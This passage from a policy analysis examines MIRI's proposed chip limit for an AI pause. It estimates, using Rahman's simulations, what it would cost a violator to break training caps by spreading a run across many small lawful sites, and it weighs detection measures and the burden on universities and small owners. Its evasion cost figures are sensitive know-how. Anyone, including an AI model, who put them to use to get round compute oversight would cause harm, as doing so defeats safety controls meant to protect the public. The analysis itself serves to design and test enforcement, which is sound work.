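MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is by far the cheapest to break. At the speed the simulator assumes, a single legal site would get about four-fifths of the way there in 740 days, so a violator needs only a little more hardware and loses little by splitting it across sites. Ten times the computation costs 19 times as much, and the next factor of ten costs more than 120 times as much.

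Model quality rises much more slowly. For $3.8 billion, the violator would get a model about as good as one trained in a single cluster on 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated size of GPT-4's training run. Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier seems too strong, since Grok 4 used about 24 times that much computation. Rahman considers the memory adjustment too pessimistic, because developers often train a small model for longer than is efficient to make it cheaper to run. This is a fair point about modest extra training, but the model in the last row gets 51 times the efficient amount.

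### How far to trust the simulation

Rahman fitted the main loss estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model. The results extrapolate from these to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman describes the extrapolations as mostly pessimistic about the violator's performance. Covenant-72B did better than the simulator had originally assumed, with compression about nine times stronger than the simulator's default at the time.

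Epoch AI's estimate of the loss is slightly smaller than the worst case in Rahman's table. It found that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5, which suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one cluster. But both estimates draw on the same 2025 experiments, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The figures for 10^26 FLOP are the least certain because they depend on splitting the model between sites, which few people have tried at scale. Under more cautious assumptions about the compression this requires, the quality-adjusted computation of a 2,000-site network falls by almost half. The estimate for 10^24 FLOP needs far less extrapolation, since the training run for Covenant-72B, a model of similar size, already used about half that much computation.

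Three other assumptions favor the violator. The simulator assumes unlimited good training data, although a run at 10^26 FLOP would need tens of trillions of tokens, more than open-web datasets have so far provided. It also assumes that every site finishes its work at the same time and that the violator has two years to train. Rahman argues that a six-month run would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but this can't be true of the cheapest cases, which barely reach their targets in 740 days. Finishing those in six months would take about four times as many chips, and somewhat more to make up for the extra sites.

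The assumed chip speed may also be too high. Rahman's figures for the 10^24 case imply that chips run at about 40 percent of their top 8-bit speed. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 12 percent for the chips in Covenant-72B. At that rate, the cheapest violation would cost around $4 million instead of $1.6 million. A better-engineered run could recover much of the lost speed, and either sum is small for a company or a wealthy individual.

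### The memory test

In April 2026, MIRI responded to this work by adding the memory limit that Rahman proposed, 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, to its definition of a cluster, alongside the speed limit (MIRI, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026).

Rahman estimates that the change cuts the largest model an unregistered site can train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. To get an equally good model, a violator would need about five times as many sites. Rahman also estimates that the change raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly 50 percent, from $31 million to about $46 million, while MIRI wrote that it nearly doubles the cost of training frontier-scale models. Rahman's figure is probably the better one, because the paper came out seven weeks later and gives a specific target.

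The memory test covers only sites with more than 1,280 gigabytes. Each site in the 10^24 and 10^26 cases has 16 H100s and therefore exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so the test does not affect either case. Of the three legal thresholds that Rahman examined, the test makes only the middle one more expensive to break.

Lowering the memory limit slightly wouldn't help much. By a common rule of thumb, an efficient run uses about 20 training tokens per weight, so the ideal model for a run of 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion weights. This is also the largest model that fits within the memory limit in Rahman's simulation. The authority would have to set the limit well below 1,280 gigabytes to force a violator training at MIRI's threshold to use a badly undersized model.

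The memory limit's benefit at 10^25 FLOP also depends on slow internet. When Rahman reran that case with 300 Mbps connections instead of 100, the cheapest hardware already complied with the limit and cost only $19 million, though the model was somewhat worse. MIRI described the new definition as closing the loophole. Rahman concluded more cautiously that the memory limit makes evasion more expensive and complicated but still possible.

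Lowering the chip limit would also be a weak response. If Epoch AI's figure holds at larger scales, a violator who doubles the number of sites needs only about 15 percent more computation. Cutting the limit from 16 chips to eight would make violations only slightly harder, mostly because each site would have less memory, and it would force the authorities to regulate many more lawful owners.

### Finding a dispersed run

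Rahman rated six countermeasures against private groups and against governments:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for informants | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
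| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A register helps because distributed training wastes computation, so a violator needs more chips than a single cluster would and has more to account for. The register works well against a run that needs thousands of chips but much less well against a $1.6 million purchase, and MIRI's draft doesn't require owners below the limit to register. Rahman also thinks widespread location checks would rule out distributed training. That looks optimistic, since the checks would show small groups of chips in ordinary places, which is lawful. To spot a violation, the authorities would also need to know that the groups had the same owner. Most chips already in use lack the features these checks need, and a violator could mix them with newer ones.

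Informants become more useful as a run grows, because every site needs people to install and maintain the equipment. Rahman's proposal is modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The Senate has since passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a similar program for chip exports. The largest case in Rahman's paper has fewer than 5,000 sites, and the 10^24 case is small enough for a few trusted people to run. MIRI's argument that an illegal network could not keep every technician quiet depends on the network needing tens of thousands of sites. Informants are also of little use against a government that controls its own courts and police.

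Inspectors who find one site may find evidence of the others. A similar arrangement, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year, is a good precedent. Training with newer methods can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of all suspected sites. Even then, the authorities might be unable to prove that a group of chips that looked lawful was part of a larger network. Requiring owners to explain heavy traffic between sites would help.

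In theory, bandwidth caps would work by making distributed training much more expensive. At 10 Mbps per site, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $2.8 billion, some 90 times more than at 100 Mbps. But the average American home uploads at 57 Mbps, so the cap would slow down ordinary households, and Rahman rejects it for that reason. The much lower caps that Scher and Thiergart propose are more practical because they apply to data centers the authorities already know about.

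Monitoring internet traffic looks hopeless for now as a way to detect this kind of training. Most traffic is encrypted, so the authorities could see only how much data went where. Even in runs above 10^25 FLOP, each of Rahman's simulated sites uses under 40 Mbps, less than an ordinary household connection can carry. More research might find a recognizable pattern in the traffic, though Rahman expects violators to keep the advantage.

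Ordinary financial investigation could also help detect this kind of training. A private company that spent $441 million on chips and scattered them across hundreds of sites would very likely attract attention, but a startup that spent $1.6 million would look like many others.

Governments can keep purchases and staff secret much more easily than private groups can, but they have less reason to disperse their chips. A government that could hide 1,000 chips in one building would reach 10^24 FLOP in days, so it would gain little from running many tiny sites for two years. Distributed training at lawful sites is therefore mainly a problem of private violators. Registers and informants work best against this group, but only if the run is big enough to involve many people.

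### Whether training caps can survive

Some analysts think policymakers worry too much about decentralized training. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, argue that only around a dozen companies own enough of it to train frontier models, even across several locations. A government could watch those companies' chip purchases. Each data center would still be too big to hide, and linking them would take conspicuous construction work. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

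Epoch AI later reached a milder version of this conclusion. It found that training over the internet was probably feasible at frontier scale, but that its enthusiasts were unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but were still about 1,000 times smaller. Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, had enough power at its peak to complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Growth may also have slowed. At 20-fold a year, a run about nine times the size of Covenant-72B would be expected by December 2026, but no later run comes close.

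Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in autumn 2024, argues that developers can avoid any threshold by splitting a training run into small enough pieces. It adds that almost everyone in AI would benefit from better distributed training, since large companies can't get enough electricity in one place, universities have a few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers face export controls. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, have since examined distributed training as a lawful way for Europe to build frontier models despite its scattered chips and limited power. Ansari reports a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. Ansari warns that if distributed training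 keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

The two sides mostly have different thresholds in mind. Heim and Pilz are right about frontier models. If Rahman's estimates are roughly correct, a violator who used only lawful sites would have to spend billions of dollars on a model several years behind the frontier. A company also wouldn't do this to escape present laws. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to be transparent and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million, so avoiding it would cost thousands of times more than breaking it.

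The skeptics are much closer to the truth about a cap of 10^24 FLOP. That is 1/500 of the compute used in frontier training runs and only about twice the size of a run that a loose network of strangers has already completed. Breaking the cap would be cheap, and a developer with no legal alternative under a ban might pay a high price. A limit of 16 chips can't reliably prevent violations at that level, but it makes each further increase in compute much more expensive. This may be enough if MIRI is right that models just above its cap are not yet dangerous, though the margin between the cap and dangerous models shrinks as algorithms improve.

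Reinforcement learning weakens the optimists' case further, as the Transformer article acknowledges. Separate machines can generate a model's attempts at a task with little communication. In the 2025 project INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated attempts used to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. Those machines did about four times as much computing as the machines that updated the weights. One site with sixteen H100s could reach MIRI's post-training limit in 73 days, and five such sites could reach it in about two weeks if they worked together efficiently.

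## The burden on universities, small firms and individuals

Lowering a chip limit makes it slightly harder to spread a training run over many sites that each comply, but it also subjects more owners who have never trained a large model to the rule. Researchers have good data on the chips that universities use, much less on those of small firms, and almost none on those of individuals.

### Universities

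Most academic AI projects use very few chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on large general-purpose models accepted at eight AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. The most common type was Nvidia's A100, and four of those equal about 1.3 H100s. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 50 academics, who typically had access to one to eight GPUs. Only 10 percent had access to any H100s.

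These counts of chips per project are probably too low. Only about 17 percent of the papers stated how many GPUs the work used. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's account, 46 percent of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported.

The chips a research project uses are usually part of a larger cluster shared by many projects, and MIRI's limit applies to the whole cluster. Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia*, counted 2,241 GPUs at nine institutions in October 2024, serving more than 6,000 researchers. Seven of the nine institutions probably exceeded the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

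Single departments can exceed it too. University of Chicago's *AI Cluster* (updated May 2026) lists 158 chips for computer science researchers. University of Manchester's *New Nvidia Chips Accelerate Manchester Research* (2026) describes the addition of four servers with eight H200s each, and an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. Stony Brook Medicine's *New Computing System Expands AI3 Infrastructure for Machine Learning* (2025) describes one server with eight H100s as the most powerful machine in the university's AI institute cluster. Other universities have far more chips. Texas A&M bought 760 H200s for $45 million, and an expansion takes Harvard's Kempner Institute to 1,144 chips. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025) lists more than 5,000 across the university.

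| Owner | Chips | H100-equivalents | Limits that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical academic project | 4, often A100s | about 1.3 | None |
| Stony Brook Medicine, best server | 8 H100s | 8 | None by itself |
| University of Sydney | 108 V100s | about 14 | 8 |
| University of Manchester, new servers | 32 H200s | 32 | 8 and 16 |
| University of Chicago, computer science | 92 A40s, 52 L40S, 14 H100s | about 47 | 8 and 16 |
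| University of Adelaide | 200 A100s | 63 | 8 and 16 |
| University of Melbourne | 408, mostly A100s | about 170 | 8, 16 and 64 |
| Texas A&M | 760 H200s | 760 | 8, 16 and 64 |
| Kempner Institute | 1,144 of four types | about 950 | 8, 16 and 64 |
| UT Austin | More than 5,000 | well above 1,000 | All four |

The institutions reported their chip counts. The H100-equivalents are estimates based on the chips' rated speeds, except where every chip is an H100 or H200. Adelaide is one H100-equivalent below a limit of 64, and the Kempner Institute would probably cross 1,000 with its next purchase.

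Nobody has counted how many universities worldwide a limit would cover. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the large shared computers at more than 50 leading American universities. Judging by the size of those computers, nearly all of these universities would exceed a limit of 16 chips. A reasonable guess is that a limit of 16 would cover almost every American university that does a lot of research, a limit of 64 perhaps half, and a limit of 1,000 only a handful.

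The memory limit that MIRI added in April 2026 cuts the number of 80-gigabyte A100s an owner can keep from 50 to 16. A department with three eight-chip A100 servers is now covered, even though they have less combined computing power than eight H100s. An owner can keep only nine of the newer H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each. Sydney's old V100s are under the speed limit but would exceed the memory limit even in their 16-gigabyte version. The change falls heavily on universities because the A100 was the chip researchers used most in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied.

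### Small firms

Public lists of AI clusters provide little information about small firms. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* draws mainly on research papers, news and press releases, which rarely mention a firm with 40 chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) names company clusters with thousands of chips or more. According to the index, its counts for national research systems are exact where operators publish them, while those for large private companies are estimates.

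Any figure for small firms is therefore an inference. If a tenth of the chips with small or unknown owners are in clusters of about 50, as roughly assumed earlier, the world has about 6,700 such clusters, but the real number could easily be several times higher or lower.

Many AI startups rent their chips, so their cloud providers would have to register and the startups would only have to follow the providers' conditions. Owners in this size range are more likely to be film studios, engineering companies, hospitals, small cloud hosts and trading firms.

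### Individuals

Scher and colleagues say that individuals rarely own 16 H100s. No survey has tested this, but it is almost certainly true, because two servers with 16 H100s cost about $660,000 at Rahman's prices and would draw as much power as roughly 20 average American homes.

It would take roughly 110 RTX 3090 gaming cards to exceed 16 H100-equivalents, so a household with one or two gaming computers is far below that. The individuals most likely to exceed it are people who bought graphics cards to mine ether, a cryptocurrency that stopped relying on such hardware in 2022. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That is about right for good gaming cards from recent years, but the gap is much larger for an ordinary family computer.

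The rule as worded could still affect places such as gaming cafés. MIRI's definition adds up all chips in the same place, regardless of who uses them or whether they are linked, so a café with 48 RTX 4090 computers would be a covered cluster. Moving those computers to a monitored data center would close the café. An exemption for separate personal computers would solve this at little risk, as long as it ended if the owner linked them to train a model.

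### The size of a university lab's cluster

MIRI also claims that 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab, which fits if "lab" means a single research group. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes researchers who start on a workstation with one GPU and then move to "a handful" of shared servers with eight A100s each. Five such servers are equivalent to about 13 H100s.

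The claim does not fit shared clusters, where most academic chips are. The Chicago department has about three times the limit and the Kempner Institute about 60 times. The University of Georgia spent $2.4 million on a single expansion that included 48 H100s. Shu and colleagues also describe "condominium" arrangements, in which professors buy servers for a university's shared cluster. A professor who owns one four-chip server in such a cluster would be covered because of the other chips in it.

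### Uses other than training large models

MIRI lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, though many supercomputers run physics and chemistry simulations. Read strictly, the example would include machines with no AI chips. It should cover only supercomputers whose AI chips exceed the limit.

MIRI has a good reason to include supercomputers that have AI chips. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 37,632 GPUs and is used for climate models, fusion research and molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move. At 50 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, it would reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half.

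Universities often run AI and other research on the same machines. Kitaeff and colleagues found that AI dominated GPU use at most of the Australian institutions, but the same clusters also served computational chemistry, molecular dynamics and astronomy. Several institutions had also bought graphics cards for visualizing results. Moving such a cluster because of its AI work would also move the other research that runs on it.

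MIRI's draft explicitly allows and encourages research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate and robots for particular tasks, but the chips used for that research would still count toward the limit.

For medical imaging, the main problem with moving chips to a monitored site is that patients' scans would have to move there too. Hospitals often keep scans in their own buildings for legal reasons, and Kitaeff and colleagues name control over where data are kept as one reason institutions run their own clusters.

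Robots need chips on board to react quickly. If each robot in a warehouse carried a processor rated at a fifth of an H100, 81 robots would exceed the limit, and moving their chips to a data center would make the robots useless. A sensible rule would exempt chips built into vehicles, robots and medical devices, but still count spare chips a company keeps on a shelf.

### What an owner would have to do

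The owner of a cluster above the limit would first register it with the government. Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to have ready access to records of academic purchases, which would make universities among the easiest owners to check.

A cluster of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to a larger monitored site, with 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval. The owner would then use the chips over the internet, declare the work done on them and let inspectors repeat some of it. The draft also asks governments to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers. Many university clusters combine the two, including Chicago's, which has 2,960 ordinary processor cores. Scher and colleagues say that this separation isn't strictly necessary, and dropping it would spare universities a lot of trouble.

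Working on a distant machine would not be new to most researchers. Some academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey already waited two or three days for shared chips. Paperwork is familiar too. Wichita State University requires staff and students to file an export-compliance request and get a supervisor's approval before they can use its H200s, according to *WSU's BeoShock High-Performance Computing environment sees substantial upgrade*.

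The rules on training would rarely affect a typical project. At 50 percent utilization, four A100s would need about six months to reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days, which would use about a tenth of that amount. But a researcher with 24 H100s would reach the threshold in five days.

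### A department with three servers

Suppose a university department keeps three eight-chip H100 servers in one building and uses them for medical imaging research and student projects. The 24 chips cost $600,000 at Rahman's prices, or nearly $1 million including the rest of the server hardware.

The department reports the servers on the first day. It then needs a monitored site with about 34 kilowatts to spare, a date for the move and the CTB's approval. The servers can keep running during the 14 days' notice. They might be out of use for two weeks if the new site is ready, but the wait could be much longer if thousands of other owners are looking for space at the same time, as they might be around day 100 of MIRI's timetable.

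| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Packing, insured transport and reinstallation | $30,000 once | Assumed |
| Space and cooling at the new site | $80,000 a year | 34 kilowatts at an assumed $200 per kilowatt a month |
| Records, declarations and help for inspectors | $30,000 a year | A quarter of one employee's time, assumed |
| Two weeks without the servers | $8,000 | Loss of value over a five-year life |
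| Or three months without them, renting 24 H100s instead | $130,000 | Assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour |

The first year would cost about $150,000 to $270,000, or 15 to 27 percent of the servers' price. Later years would cost about $110,000 each. Savings in another budget would offset part of this, because the university would spend less on space and cooling on campus.

Repairs would become slower. Meta had one hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours on its cluster of 16,384 H100s, according to figures that Rahman cites. At that rate, 24 chips would have about four failures a year. If a failure required a new chip, the replacement would count as a transfer and require 14 days' notice, and the broken chip would stay on the register until the CTB certified its destruction.

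The department might prefer to keep two servers on campus and give up the third. The draft may not allow this, because it bans splitting a covered cluster so that the remainder falls below the limit. Allowing owners to send only the excess to a monitored site would spare this department most of the disruption. The authorities would be unable to monitor the 16 chips left on campus, but the law already lets anybody else keep that many.

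### Paying the owners

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop, the Supreme Court ruled that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for movable goods it takes from private owners. The government would also have to pay for a university department's servers if it seized them.

MIRI's draft lets owners keep their chips but restricts where they can run them. Courts usually judge limits on the use of property by weighing the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the rule, and they often rule against the owner. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court said that health and safety inspections generally don't count as takings. Forcing somebody to move a machine to another building isn't clearly a limit on use or an inspection. Congress would do better to set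 compensation in the law than to leave thousands of owners to sue.

Compensating owners would be affordable. Buying every chip in 6,700 clusters of 50 H100-equivalents, at $25,000 per H100-equivalent, would cost about $8 billion, less than a quarter of the estimated cost of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. Compensation would probably also make enforcement easier by giving honest owners a reason to come forward, but it would not stop an owner who wants the chips for a prohibited project.

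### Shared public clusters

Governments could give displaced researchers time on large monitored machines, such as Horizon, which the US National Science Foundation is funding at UT Austin. This would make enforcement easier because inspectors would have fewer places to visit. However, someone could also use a large machine to exceed the training cap much faster, so it would need closer supervision.

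Access is the weak point of moving chip owners to a shared, monitored site. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that researchers at the top category of American research universities made up about 71 percent of the users of shared national machines from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found that, of 87 academic clusters, 12 admit outside users only after experts review a written proposal and nine require a simple request. A student who wants to try an idea for an afternoon will not write a proposal. Each displaced owner should get a guaranteed share of the monitored site, at least equal to the chips it gave up.

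A halt to large training runs would free plenty of capacity for researchers. The Australian institutions had an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users. One percent of the world's AI chips, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, would supply 570,000 researchers at the same rate, with better chips than most of them use now.

Shu and colleagues recommend that universities address the chip shortage more cheaply by pooling their clusters and using idle GPUs. They also describe decentralized reinforcement learning as a promising way to train AI on campus. MIRI's draft would make this very difficult, because it covers chips that work together across different sites and restricts research on distributed training.

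### Exempting particular uses

Exemptions for rendering, biology or climate science would help the owners least interested in training AI, but they would weaken enforcement more than any other option, because an exempt owner could switch to training in a day.

An exemption might be safe if the hardware enforced it. MIRI's draft would let the CTB restrict the length of the numbers chips can process. Many physics and climate simulations use 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about 30 times more slowly than 8-bit numbers. About 470 H100s locked to 64-bit arithmetic could therefore train a model only about as fast as 16 unrestricted ones. The lock would have to withstand an owner with physical access to the chips, and no existing chip is known to have a lock that does. A 64-bit exemption also would not help with rendering or much of molecular dynamics, which mostly use shorter numbers.

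### More time, or a higher limit

Extra time would let universities finish projects and find space, but the length of an extension has to depend on the size of the cluster. At the speed MIRI assumes, 24 H100s need 16 months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a one-year extension would be fairly safe, but 64 H100s would need only six months. Extensions this long would still give either cluster time to reach the limit on further training of existing models, which 24 chips could do in seven weeks. Inspectors could check for such training by making unannounced visits to the few universities that asked for more time.

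Raising the limit to 64 would spare the department with three servers, along with the Manchester, Chicago and Adelaide clusters if MIRI also raised or removed its memory limit. But it would cut the time a violator needs to break the training cap from two years to six months. A limit of 1,000 would remove the burden from nearly all universities, but a cluster of that size could break the cap in 12 days.

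A better compromise might be to leave clusters of 16 to 64 chips where they are, require owners to register them, and inspect them at short notice. This would save each owner the cost of moving the chips and renting space. But the authority would need many more inspectors, since it would have to visit thousands of small sites instead of a few large ones.

### Privacy and research freedom

Critics of such a regime have a strong privacy argument where universities are concerned. To check declared work, inspectors would have to see researchers' unpublished code and data, and some inspectors would represent a foreign government. Scher and colleagues reply that the CTB's staff would see training data only under supervision, with their access logged. This would deter casual theft, but inspectors could still remember ideas they had seen.

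The restriction of research freedom is a more serious objection, though it applies mainly to MIRI's ban on certain AI research. The draft would forbid people to teach or publish banned work. Hao and colleagues found that 47 percent of the papers they studied were mainly about developing algorithms, and many of these would at least need a ruling on whether they were restricted. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary to keep better algorithms from undermining the cap.

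The chip limit by itself would do much less damage. In a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than computing power as an important factor in a project's success. In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, though, two-thirds of the academics who responded rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at three out of five or lower. Those academics were already short of chips without a chip limit, and a monitored cluster with guaranteed access could leave many of them better off.

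Compliance costs would fall hardest on small owners. A company with 100,000 chips can hire a team to deal with inspectors for a tiny fraction of what its hardware cost, whereas the department in the example would spend 11 percent of the price of its servers every year. MIRI's general reply is that a catastrophe would be far worse than any inconvenience. That is a fair answer to someone who objects to any limit, but it doesn't explain why a university department should pay for everyone else's safety. Government payments would remove most of that unfairness.
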